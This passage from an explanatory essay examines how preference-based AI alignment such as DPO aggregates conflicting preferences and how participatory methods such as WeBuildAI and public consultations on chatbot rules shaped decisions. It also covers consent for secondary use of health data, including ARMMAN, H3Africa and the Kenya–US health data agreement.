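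The size of each group also matters. If every woman counts equally, A wins on average whenever women without phones make up less than two sevenths (about 29%) of the total. A programme that counts only its registered subscribers may therefore choose A without deciding that anyone counts for less. Someone who thinks gains matter more for people who are worse off would still choose B at some smaller shares. That weighting is a moral judgment, and it needs a separate defence from the estimate of how many women lack a phone.

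### Why DPO follows a Borda count

Including women without phones in the data may not be enough. Suppose the three groups supply equal numbers of comparisons between A and B, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with points as the reward. Phone owners gain 3 points from A and choose it 95% of the time. Women who share a phone gain 1 point and choose it 73% of the time. Women without a phone lose 5 points and choose it less than 1% of the time. Overall, A wins 56% of the comparisons, so DPO learns to favour A even though B gives more points on average.

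A strong preference can affect choices only up to a limit. Even if A left women without phones 50 points worse off than B, A would still win 56% of the comparisons.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, explain this with the Borda count, a voting method that gives an option points for each rival it beats. In their version, an answer's score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another answer, $y'$, drawn from the mix of answers in the data, $D$:

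$$\mathrm{NBC}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\left[\Pr(y\succ y')\right]$$

DPO fits one reward, $\hat r$, to everybody's comparisons at once. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the best fit makes each answer's predicted win rate equal its actual one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\left[\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)\right]=\mathrm{NBC}(y)$$

If the predicted win rate for an answer were too low, raising its reward would improve the fit. The predicted rate rises with $\hat r(y)$, so an answer with a higher win rate must get a higher reward. DPO therefore ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. When everyone has the same preferences, this order also matches people's rewards, but when people differ, it may not match the order of their average rewards.

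A Borda count can favour an answer that nobody likes much. In one example, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 4/3 and medium ones have 1, but DPO ranks medium first. The winner can also depend on which other answers are in the data. In another example, raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two DPO prefers, although nobody's preferences change.

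Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank options by average reward from anonymous comparisons alone. In the phone example, A could win 56% of comparisons because women without phones hate it and the other two groups like it, or because all three groups slightly prefer it. A is worse on average in the first case and better in the second, but the data look the same. A developer can partly correct for this if she knows which pairs of comparisons came from the same person. She can do better by labelling the groups and training a separate reward model for each, though this takes more resources. She still can't train one for a group that supplies no comparisons.

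### Rules that protect people who lose

The Social Choice Language Model, which Verma and colleagues introduced in *Balancing Act*, makes the weighing explicit. A planner might type "prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". A language model writes 20 candidate reward functions, and a separate component scores each one on how well it serves each part of the command. The planner then chooses how to combine the scores:

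| Rule | What it maximises | Groups with phones only | All three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum | A (14 against 10) | B (15 against 14) |
| Nash | The product | A (48 against 25) | B (125 against 0) |
| Egalitarian | The lowest score | A (6 against 5) | B (5 against 0) |

The last two columns apply the rules to the phone example. (The researchers' formula for the Nash rule requires scores above zero, but replacing A's 0 with a tiny positive number gives the same result.)

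In simulations based partly on ARMMAN's data, the method raised engagement in the groups that planners wanted to favour by a combined 13.1%, against 6.8% for the earlier Decision-Language Model. With an added clause asking for little change among groups the planner hadn't mentioned, the gain was 15.4% and unintended shifts fell by about two thirds. Asking the earlier model in words to avoid such shifts barely reduced them and eliminated the gain. These results depend on simulated effects of live calls, because ARMMAN had made too few such calls to estimate the real effects well.

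The "voters" in this system are the clauses of the planner's command, not the mothers. Verma and colleagues prove that if every score is between 0.9 and 1/0.9 times its true value, the chosen function is at most 19% worse than the best one by the planner's rule. That guarantee covers errors in the scores for existing clauses, but it doesn't cover the omission of a group that has no clause or whose defining trait the programme doesn't record. The researchers note that the method could combine commands from several users, so groups of mothers could write their own.

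Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure how a model's decisions affect each person. They represent a person's preferences as a list of weights on features of the options, such as cost or waiting time. An "impact vector" records how far the model's choices favour each feature compared with choosing at random. Multiplying each weight by the matching entry in the impact vector and adding the results gives that person's gain or loss. Because this calculation is linear, a designer can maximise total welfare while requiring that nobody falls below a set minimum.

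In the phone example, suppose a planner gives half the weight to phone owners, half to women who share a phone and none to women without one. She then sets a floor for the last group, which must get at least 2 points on average. The programme can now choose A at most 60% of the time, because women without phones get 5 points in the other 40%, which averages to 2. Giving them a weight of 0.4, and each of the other groups 0.5, has the same result. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a floor always works by adding weight to people who would otherwise fall below it.

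Researchers tested several rules on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Standard RLHF and maximising total welfare both left some people worse off than random choices would have. Rules that guaranteed everyone a minimum level of welfare prevented this but reduced average welfare, mainly because a small number of people had preferences that were hard to accommodate. The researchers also show that, under their assumptions, RLHF has the same effects as answering each question by picking an annotator at random and copying that person's choice, so people who never annotate are never picked.

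The method estimates each person's preferences from her own choices and treats more consistent choices as a sign of stronger preferences. A tired or confused woman who contradicts herself will therefore seem to care less than she does. Comparisons also can't show who is worst off. If women without phones had 10 more points under both policies, they would make the same choices, but they would be the best off and the egalitarian rule would pick A. To protect the worst off, a programme needs information about health or income as well as preferences.

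### How good the estimate has to be

The floor of 2 points works only if the planner knows what policy A does to women without phones. If she believes they get 3 points from A when they get none, she will conclude A satisfies the floor and choose it every time. Each of these rules requires an estimate of the silent group's gains and losses, and leaving the group out amounts to assuming that both policies are equally good for it.

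The estimate doesn't always have to be precise. If policy B gives everyone 5 points, the utilitarian rule picks A when women without phones get more than 1 point from it. The Nash rule picks A above about 2.6 points, and the egalitarian rule above 5. If visits to a random sample of these women show that they get between 0 and 1, all three rules pick B and the planner can stop measuring. If they get between 3 and 4, the utilitarian and Nash rules pick A while the egalitarian rule picks B. More visits wouldn't settle which rule to use, because that depends on how much the worst-off women should count.

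## What have participatory methods changed in practice?

A planner can't determine from data how much the worst-off women should count, but she could let the women decide. Participatory methods give people a share in the decisions that affect them. Health researchers and city planners used these methods for decades before AI developers took an interest, and learned early that many people can take part without changing anything.

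### Participation before AI

In community-based participatory research, members of a community help to study their own problems by working with researchers to choose the question, collect the data and decide what to do about the findings. *Review of Community-Based Research* (Israel, Schulz and colleagues, 1998) sets out principles for this work, including shared control and results that benefit the community as well as the researchers.

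*Effect of a participatory intervention with women's groups on birth outcomes and maternal depression* (Tripathy, Nair and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial in the Indian states of Jharkhand and Odisha. Women met every month with a local facilitator, who used stories and picture cards so that nobody needed to read. They decided which problems around childbirth mattered most, chose their own remedies, tried them and judged the results. Over three years, the odds of a newborn dying were 32% lower in areas with groups than in areas without. A related trial in Bangladesh, with far fewer groups for its population, found no significant effect. The Indian women also learned about safe births at the meetings, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from letting them choose.

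*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), by Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the US government on citizen participation, ranks forms of participation by how much power they give people. The last column below applies her eight rungs to a phone service like ARMMAN's.

| Rung | Arnstein's name | What it could mean for mothers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Citizen control | Mothers run the service |
| 7 | Delegated power | Mothers hold most of the seats on the committee that decides who gets calls |
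| 6 | Partnership | Mothers and managers must agree on the priorities |
| 5 | Placation | Two mothers join a board of twelve |
| 4 | Consultation | Staff survey mothers, then decide alone |
| 3 | Informing | Staff explain how the software chooses |
| 2 | Therapy | Staff hold meetings to change the mothers' attitudes, not the service |
| 1 | Manipulation | Mothers sit on a committee that exists to approve the plan |

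On Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, the bottom two rungs are non-participation and the top three are citizen power. She called the middle three tokenism because people on those rungs can speak but can't make anyone act on what they say.

A higher rung on the ladder isn't always better. A mother with a newborn may want a say in who gets calls without wanting to manage a call centre. The ladder also doesn't show which participants hold the power. In *Localizing Development* (2013), a World Bank review of research on participation in aid projects, Mansuri and Rao found that people who take part in civic activities tend to be richer, better educated, male and politically connected. A committee of such people could control a programme completely without its poorest beneficiaries gaining any influence.

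A deliberative panel, such as a citizens' jury, tries to avoid this by choosing its members at random. It usually works as follows:

1. The organiser picks a question that is still open and promises in advance to respond to the answer.
2. It invites people at random, then draws a panel from those who accept so that the members resemble the population in age, sex, income and so on.
3. It pays the members and covers travel and childcare.
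4. The members question experts and people with opposing views.
5. They discuss the options in small groups with a facilitator.
6. They vote or write recommendations, with their reasons.
7. The organiser publishes its reply, including its reasons for rejecting anything.

Organisers can still reject what participants recommend. In 2002, NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to pay for, set up an advisory Citizens Council of 30 people. Most of the council later wanted NICE to make an exception for people in immediate danger of death, even when saving them was unusually expensive. NICE refused because the money would have come from other patients. It published its reasons, so outsiders can see which advice it rejected and why.

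### WeBuildAI and the people who ate the food

Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff used to choose a recipient for each donation by hand, and on a busy day one person could handle over 100 donations. They often picked whichever organisation was convenient or came to mind, so 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that recommends recipients according to priorities set by people involved with the charity.

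Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation saves driving but can miss the places that need it most. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each said how they would balance the two. In a one-hour session, every participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in eight factors, such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. The researchers used these choices to estimate the weight, $\beta$, that each person gave to each factor. In person $i$'s model, a recipient with factors $x_1$ to $x_8$ scores

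$$u_i(x)=\beta_{i1}x_1+\beta_{i2}x_2+\dots+\beta_{i8}x_8$$

This resembles fitting a reward model, except that each participant gets a separate one, so this stage doesn't average out their disagreements. Participants could also write their own rules by giving points to each factor, and then choose whichever model represented them better. Of the 15 who got that far, 10 chose the model trained on their comparisons and 5 chose their own rules.

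Writing rules and comparing pairs could bring out different priorities in the same person. One staff member prioritised poor areas when she wrote rules but travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. She kept the model trained on the pairs. Preference-based fine-tuning normally relies on comparisons alone, so it would have recorded only the priorities she showed when comparing pairs.

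For each donation, all 23 models rank the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Participants also said how much each group's votes should count, and the researchers averaged their answers:

| Group | Models | Share of votes | Votes per model (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
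| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 people who answered gave staff the most weight, because staff know the whole operation. One staff member's model therefore counts as much as the models of about five recipient organisations combined.

*WeBuildAI* compares the algorithm's choices for 1,760 past donations with what staff had done:

| | Staff | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 means every organisation gets the same) | 68 | 42 |
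| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm sent food to more places, and to poorer ones, without longer drives. But the test doesn't show how much of this came from participation. The old pattern was partly habit, and choosing eligible organisations at random spread the food more evenly than the algorithm did, with a Gini index of 32. An algorithm built from the three staff models alone might have done as well, but the test didn't include one.

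The people who ate the food didn't take part. Lee and colleagues explain that pantries don't usually tell clients where their food comes from, so clients have no experience of the trade-offs between donors, drivers and pantries. The charity also had no contact details for clients, for privacy reasons. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. The eight factors came from an earlier study of the same charity, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo's *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, which included interviews with clients. Clients may therefore have influenced which factors the models used, but they had no vote on how much each factor should count.

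The first explanation is weak, because clients don't need to understand delivery routes to say whether food should go first to the poorest area or to whoever has waited longest. The lack of contact details is a real obstacle, but pantry staff could have invited clients in person. Boulder Food Rescue's *BFR Participation Framework* (2019) describes a charity whose clients can give feedback, volunteer and help make decisions about its programmes. Its research for the framework included people who had trouble getting food but received none from the charity.

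Leaving clients out could change who gets a donation. Suppose three pantries could take it. Near is close to the donor, Far serves a much poorer area, and Middle is in between. Staff and donors rank them Near, Middle, Far, while recipient organisations and volunteers rank them in the reverse order. Each vote gives 2 points to the pantry ranked first and 1 to the pantry ranked second.

| | Near | Middle | Far |
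|---|---|---|---|
| WeBuildAI's four groups | 114 | 100 | 86 |
| The same groups, but clients get 20% of the votes and prefer Far | 91.2 | 100 | 108.8 |

The participants were better off than most pantry clients. They had answered an email from the charity, and all but one were white. Of the 16 who gave personal details, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. They were paid $10 an hour for four or five sessions and a workshop over a year, and eight stopped early because their schedules or jobs changed. Someone living on hourly wages might be unable to accept those terms. Lee and colleagues acknowledged these barriers and planned to recruit clients and members of minorities in later work.

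Participants said the process made them trust the algorithm and the charity more, though one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight staff gave to poverty. A staff member who had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives began to doubt this when she saw their models.

Lee and colleagues planned to deploy the algorithm next. Food Rescue Hero's *People over algorithms* describes a platform that the Pittsburgh charity originally developed. The platform suggests recipients partly by how long it has been since their last donation. WeBuildAI also used that factor, but the overlap doesn't show that the participants' votes still affect the platform's suggestions.

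### Public input on general AI models

A food charity can identify most of the people its algorithm affects, but a company whose chatbot has users in nearly every country can't. The main experiments in consulting the public have started with people who are easy to reach online.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults used an online platform called Polis to write and vote on rules for a chatbot, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned widely supported statements into a constitution, which overlapped with its own by about half, and trained an experimental model on each. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias. When Anthropic released Claude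 3 in 2024, it added one principle from the experiment, that the model should be more accessible to people with disabilities.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a consultation on the Model Spec with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Kenya, India and South Africa. About a third lived in the United States. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts OpenAI had selected and explained the rankings, but didn't review the Spec itself. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by the Spec's rules, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI notes that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may reflect that earlier training rather than support for the rules.

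The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model used them to draft changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not check the final proposals with the participants. This is consultation on Arnstein's ladder, and *WeBuildAI* calls this kind of arrangement "mediated" participation, in which people inform the designers but the designers keep control.

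OpenAI had a reasonable argument for keeping control. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a rule that looks harmless in one conversation might allow political manipulation on a large scale. This justifies overruling people on risks they couldn't see, but it is a weaker reason for overruling them on what counts as fair or offensive.

Anthropic's next large consultation reached far more people. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The results came out in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. Offering so many languages removed a language barrier that remained in OpenAI's study, but people without an account could not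 take part.

About 81% of interviewees said AI had already taken a step towards what they hoped for. That figure is weak evidence about people who tried AI and gave up, and even weaker evidence about people who have never had the chance to use it. The most common worries were unreliable answers (27%) and the effect on jobs and the economy (22%). These answers could help Anthropic decide what to work on. But the interviews covered hopes and fears about AI in general, not a choice between possible rules for Claude, so it would be hard to trace a later change in the model back to them.

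Companies also face distrust that larger samples won't fix. In a separate survey of Americans by Anthropic, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. A consultation in which the company keeps the final say still leaves those decisions to the company.

The Collective Intelligence Project runs its own consultations, called Global Dialogues, in which people discuss questions about AI through an online system that translates for them. Its *Democracy and AI* reports over 10,000 participants in six rounds during 2025, while its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports more than 6,000 in seven. The lower figure seems more likely, since one round had about 1,000 participants.

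The index describes its participants as a representative sample of the world, but two thirds of them use AI for emotional support at least once a month, so the sample can't include many people who never go online. The organisation also says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. This influence is plausible, but the organisation doesn't name a rule or product that changed because of it.

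Its Indian project, Samiksha, comes closer to the people health programmes serve. Workers recruited through Karya, a data company, write questions and judge models' answers in 11 Indian languages, on subjects including healthcare. They have made more than 100,000 judgments, and ARMMAN is among the organisation's evaluation partners. The workers are paid, which answers the common objection that participation lets companies collect valuable knowledge from poor people for nothing. But in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues distinguish participation as work from participation that gives people power. Karya's workers do a useful job, but other people have usually decided its purpose.

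### Asking the least connected first

Consultations like these begin with people who are already online and might add others later. Tom Wein, who works at IDinsight, the consultancy that ran GiveWell's surveys, argues for the opposite order in *Good evidence as a starting point for more democratic technology* (2026). He points out that governments and companies set principles about what AI may do, and for whom, before anyone designs a particular product. By the time researchers ask whether people like a chatbot, it is too late to ask whether they wanted a chatbot or more nurses. He wants regular research on what kind of AI health system people want and on what terms, "starting with the least connected", with the results informing the rules before developers settle on a design.

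Kenya's constitution requires public participation in policymaking, yet Wein writes that AI strategies are being developed there with very little of it. Some African researchers have similar complaints about international efforts. TechCabal's *African-led Project To Enable Human-Centric AI Development Reaches 27 Nations* quotes Shikoh Gitau, an organiser of an African council on AI: "African people are being tokenized".

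One objection to Wein's proposal is that a woman who has never used a chatbot may have no opinion about one, and an interviewer could easily prompt her to make one up. But she knows whether she'd rather have a home visit or a call, who answers the family's phone, and whom she would trust with news about her pregnancy. Planners need that information before they choose a technology. For less familiar questions, such as whether software should decide who gets a visit, a deliberative panel could give her an explanation and time to think before she answers.

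Cost is a more serious problem. GiveWell's 2019 survey cost about $260 for each person interviewed, including design and analysis. Interviewing people with AI is far cheaper if they are already online. IDinsight is also paid to do this kind of research, so it would benefit if funders took Wein's advice. But Kenya's health insurer had to change its payment rules after the launch because so many people objected, and by then some families had already gone without care. Consulting people earlier would have delayed the scheme but might have avoided some of that harm.

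Survey organisations already know how to reach people without an internet connection. Afrobarometer (2026), a research network, gives every adult citizen in a country an equal chance of being selected at random and interviews those selected face to face. It began a new round in July 2026 and expects to cover up to 40 African countries. Face-to-face interviews matter because four in ten citizens never use the internet, and the share is much higher among poorer and less educated people, according to Afrobarometer's *Digital divide in Africa closing but participation in digitalised economy still uneven* (2025).

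Afrobarometer has so far made little use of this reach to ask about AI. The new themes it has announced for the round include financial inclusion and populism but not AI. Asunka and English's *Connected and Concerned* uses Afrobarometer data to argue that citizens' priorities should shape digital policy from the outset, but several of its figures cover only internet users. Afrobarometer's *Africans Are Increasingly Online* likewise draws on a telephone survey of internet users in seven countries. That sample is suitable for questions about passwords, but not for deciding whether a clinic should replace a nurse's visit with a chatbot. Research ICT Africa's *After Access surveys* (2026) may help fill the gap, because this year's survey of internet use and digital skills in Kenya and Rwanda includes questions about AI.

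| Consultation | Who could take part | Languages | Could non-users join? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 US adults | English | Yes, without a Claude account, but only online | An experimental model, then one principle for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Had to read English, but could give reasons in their own language | Experience with AI varied | Some changes to the Model Spec |
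| Anthropic, December 2025 | Anyone with a Claude.ai account | 70 | No | The study didn't put particular rules to participants |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | About 1,000 people per round, around 70 countries | Several, through translation | Only if they were online | Partners' plans for testing models, but no named rule |
| Afrobarometer, 2026–27 | Adult citizens chosen at random | Local languages, spoken | Yes, including people who are offline | Nothing in AI so far |

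Even a perfect survey wouldn't force anyone to act. Wein gives the example of women who process fish in Senegal. IDinsight's research showed how many jobs they create and which obstacles they face, including a lack of legal recognition. He says the research made a difference because the women's network and Greenpeace Africa used it to press the government for legal protection. Beneficiaries of a health programme seldom have an organisation like that, so they may need someone with power to back their answers, such as a funder who refuses to pay until the programme responds.

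### How to tell whether participation altered a decision

People can enjoy taking part in a decision, and trust the result more, even when the outcome stays the same. In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010), the economist Benjamin Olken reports an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages. Some villages, chosen at random, voted directly on which development projects to propose, while in the others meetings of local representatives chose. Villagers who voted were much more satisfied but mostly ended up with similar projects. The trust that WeBuildAI's participants reported is therefore poor evidence that they influenced the algorithm.

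Better evidence would compare the decision with what the organisation would have done otherwise. For an algorithm this is easy, because the developer can run it twice. Let $d_i$ be its choice in case $i$ when it includes the participants' preferences, and $d_i^{0}$ its choice without them. The share of $N$ decisions that participation changes is

$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[d_i\neq d_i^{0}\right]$$

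where the bracket counts 1 if the two choices differ and 0 if they don't. Suppose the food charity replayed its 1,760 donations, first with only the three staff models and then with all 23, and 440 went to a different organisation. Then $C$ would be 25%. Random noise can change decisions too, so the charity should also run a version in which the other 20 models come from random answers. If that changed 24% of the decisions, the participants' actual views would have made hardly any difference to the number of changes. The charity could then check whether the changed decisions at least went the way that participants wanted.

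A company can't write the same rule both with and without a consultation, so it needs records from beforehand to show what the consultation changed. It could publish its draft, the participants' recommendations, the final wording and its reasons for rejecting any recommendation. OpenAI released the data it collected, which lets outsiders check what people said. But its reviewers considered the public's views alongside product changes that were already under way, so a change that matches those views might have happened anyway. A draft dated before the consultation would help settle this, and asking participants to read the new wording would show whether OpenAI had understood them.

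A health programme working in, say, 40 districts could go further and run an experiment. Managers in each district would first write down which women should get priority for calls. The programme would then pick 20 districts at random and have a panel of mothers in each, including some without phones, decide instead. Comparing the panels' priorities with the managers' would show how often the mothers chose differently, and comparing the resulting call lists would show how many women gained or lost a call. Health records from all 40 districts could later show whether the mothers' choices led to better care.

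If the panels chose the same priorities as the managers, that would show that the managers understood the mothers well on that question, but only if the mothers were free to disagree. A panel that meets after the software is finished, or chooses from a list that managers have already narrowed, will tend to agree with the managers whatever its members want.

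## Does consent to a health service cover the use of data to build AI?

A mother who never sits on a panel may still supply data that an AI system learns from. A phone service like ARMMAN's needs some of her registration details to send her the right message in the right language. Training a model on those details and on her listening record may be secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one the programme collected it for. Whether her consent covers that depends on what the health worker asked her to agree to.

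### Forms of consent

| Form | How it works | How AI strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | She agrees to one named use, such as a study of why women stop listening | Each new model needs a new request, and many phone numbers have changed |
| Broad consent | She gives one permission for a range of future uses that nobody has specified yet | She may have had no idea that such a use was possible |
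| Tiered consent | She picks from a list, such as "this study", "other health research" or "companies" | A charity's research model can later become a company's product |
| Dynamic consent | The programme asks about each new use and lets her change her mind | She needs a phone she controls, and a trained model can't easily forget her data |
| Waiver | An ethics committee allows the use without asking her, often because the data are anonymous | Other data sets can make it possible to identify her again |
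| Community consent | Leaders or an assembly approve a study before researchers approach individuals | Women who share only a phone service may have no leaders or assembly |

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences wrote the widely used *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016) with the World Health Organization (WHO). Under the guidelines, researchers who collect data for research need specific or broad consent. For records from routine care, an informed opt-out is acceptable, in which patients are told about the research and can refuse. A research ethics committee may waive consent if the research would be impracticable without the waiver, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk. The guidelines apply to research, so a health programme that uses the same records to improve its own service may see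 that as ordinary management and never approach a committee.

Waivers of consent often depend on anonymity, and removing names doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a programme shares 7,668 women's records that include five age groups, seven levels of schooling, seven income brackets, three kinds of phone owner and six preferred call times. That allows 5 × 7 × 7 × 3 × 6 = 4,410 combinations. If the women were spread across these at random, about 18% would have a combination that nobody else had. In practice, women cluster in the common combinations, so the easiest to identify are those with unusual ones, such as a graduate with a very low income. The risk depends heavily on who gets the file, because a neighbour who knew those five facts could find her record and read the rest of it, while a stranger probably couldn't.

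### African genomes

Human Heredity and Health in Africa (H3Africa) was a ten-year genetic research programme funded mainly by the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. From the start, its projects were expected to share data and samples with other scientists for secondary use. *Obtaining informed consent for genomics research in Africa* (Munung, Marshall and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the consent documents of 13 H3Africa projects. Seven used broad consent, five used tiered consent and one used specific consent. Whether a participant could accept one study and refuse later ones therefore depended on which project had recruited her.

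H3Africa's ethics framework for genomic research and biobanking accepts broad consent but adds other protections, including community engagement and ethics review. A committee decides on outside scientists' requests for data and samples. This is practical because researchers can't trace thousands of people for each new study. But it moves the decision about each use from the participant to the committee, and a participant who would have objected may never hear about it. The framework also has a principle that research should primarily benefit African people, and a participant's consent doesn't ensure that the research has this purpose.

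In 2019, *Science* reported that the Wellcome Sanger Institute in Britain faced accusations of planning to commercialise a gene chip, a tool for reading DNA, that it had developed using African samples. Stellenbosch University in South Africa demanded its samples back. The institute denied wrongdoing. The dispute was largely about whether the original consent and contracts allowed a commercial product. Developers who train a model on health records could face the same question.

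The San, indigenous peoples of southern Africa, had a different objection, about who had given consent. In 2010 researchers published genetic data from four San men in Namibia and said each had consented on video. San leaders complained that nobody had consulted them and that parts of the published material were insulting. A man's genome also reveals things about his relatives and his people, so he can't consent for everyone it describes.

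The South African San Institute published the *San Code of Research Ethics* in 2017. The code requires researchers to respect the community as well as individuals, and to use clear language instead of academic jargon. Researchers must also follow a process managed by the San Council, from a research idea that the San help to design, through approval, to publication. Benefits can include training and jobs as well as money.

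AI models also affect people who did not supply any data. If software learns from consenting women's data that women who use their husband's phone tend to drop out, it can apply that pattern to every woman who does so, including those who refused to share anything.

### What ARMMAN's mothers agreed to

Ismail and colleagues report that health workers enrolled women in mMitra with written consent during a home or hospital visit. ARMMAN then anonymised the registration data before it went into the model.

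Behari and colleagues later reused data of this kind, covering 7,668 women with 43 features each, for their Decision-Language Model. The women had consented before anyone collected the data, ARMMAN anonymised the records before sharing them, and the researchers had ethics approval for secondary analysis. These steps protected the women more than a waiver would have. Still, a health worker at a bedside in Mumbai could hardly have described an experiment in which a language model rewrites the rules for choosing whom to call, so for that use the women depended more on the ethics reviewers' judgment than on their own.

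The fieldwork in Mumbai gives reason to doubt how much a signature at enrolment means months later. Some women had forgotten that they had enrolled, and some who had miscarried struggled to stop the calls. ARMMAN had tried to prevent this with a monthly text telling women that they could leave by phone, particularly after a miscarriage or the death of a child, and a missed-call line for leaving. But a text is little help to a woman who can't read or whose husband keeps the phone. If she doesn't answer a recorded message, the system tries again at the same time on each of the next two days, so a woman who ignores the calls can get three a week about a pregnancy she has lost. Staff phoned women around the 37th week to ask whether the baby had arrived, so someone who miscarried at 20 weeks could receive messages for another 17 weeks unless somebody stopped them sooner.

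These cases show that a woman can have a right to withdraw and still be unable to use it, and that written consent doesn't guarantee lasting understanding. They don't show that the consent behind the research was invalid, because people forget things they once understood. Ismail and colleagues spoke mainly to staff, so nobody can estimate from their study how many women had forgotten. The women they describe also may not be among the 7,668.

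Asking to stop the calls is also different from asking to withdraw data. A woman who leaves mMitra gets no more messages, but her old records may already be in a research data set. If ARMMAN has anonymised them properly to protect her privacy, nobody can tell which records are hers and delete them. A health worker would need to explain this before she signs.

### The Kenya–United States health agreement

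The U.S. and Kenyan governments signed the *Cooperation Framework* (2025) in Washington on 4 December 2025. The United States committed up to $1.6 billion over five years for work on HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and other priorities, and Kenya pledged about $850 million more of its own, according to JURIST's *Kenya dispatch*. A separate agreement covered sharing data from Kenya's entire health system. Munga and Mosero (2026) point out in *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test for the America First Global Health Strategy* that the public saw the terms only after the signing.

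The Consumers Federation of Kenya went to court within days. On 10 December a High Court judge suspended the parts of the deal that allowed the transfer of medical, epidemiological or sensitive personal health data, as allAfrica's *High Court Suspends $1.6bn Kenya-Us Health Cooperation Framework Over Data Privacy Concerns* (2025) reports. On 19 December another judge halted the whole deal until the court could hear a petition from Senator Okiya Omtatah.

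The petitioners argued that the government had consulted neither the public nor parliament, and that the deal broke Kenya's privacy and digital health laws. One of those laws requires health data to stay in Kenya, with few exceptions. According to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026), the federation also argued that Kenyan courts couldn't recall data or oversee its use once it was abroad. In *Joint CSO Advocacy on Kenya USA Health Framework* (2025), published by the Kenyan health-rights group KELIN, civil society organisations warned that records might be combined into totals only after reaching American systems, which would defeat the purpose of sharing totals.

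The government replied that it would share only aggregate data, meaning totals in dashboards and reports, and that Kenya would own all of it. President William Ruto said the attorney general had checked that Kenyan law would govern the data (Reuters, *Kenyan court suspends health pact with US to hear data privacy case*, 2025). A US State Department spokesperson also said the data belonged to Kenya (allAfrica, *U.S. Says Only Epidemiological Data Will Be Shared Amid Privacy Fears*, 2025). The health secretary pointed to a clause against sharing individual records "to the maximum extent practical" (Citizen Digital, *Health Ministry dispels data breach claims in new Kenya-US health deal*). He called the clause a firm guardrail, but the word "practical" allows exceptions.

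Aggregating health data addresses the fear that a foreign official will read someone's medical file well, but it protects people in small groups less well. If a dashboard shows one new HIV diagnosis among pregnant teenagers at a village clinic in March, the neighbours may know who it is. A patient might also object to the purpose of a model trained on totals alone, such as one that predicts outbreaks by district, even if the totals identify nobody.

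### What happened in 2026

The Kenyan government appealed, warning that the suspension threatened care for about 1.4 million people. On 12 May the Court of Appeal lifted the order of 19 December. According to allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026), the court did so because patients on treatment for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria could die if the programme stopped, reasoning that was reported in October. The judges stressed that they weren't deciding whether the deal was constitutional. It is unclear whether the narrower order of 10 December on data transfers remained in force.

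On 8 December 2026 the High Court declared both agreements void. KELIN's 2026 announcement of the ruling reports that the process had breached the constitution's rules on public participation, transparency and accountability. The judge also refused the government's request for a 30-day delay. ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026) adds that she found the data-sharing agreement itself unconstitutional, but does not say whether privacy was a reason. On KELIN's account, the decision depended on how the government made the deal, so it gives little guidance on whether patients must consent before a government shares totals drawn from their records.

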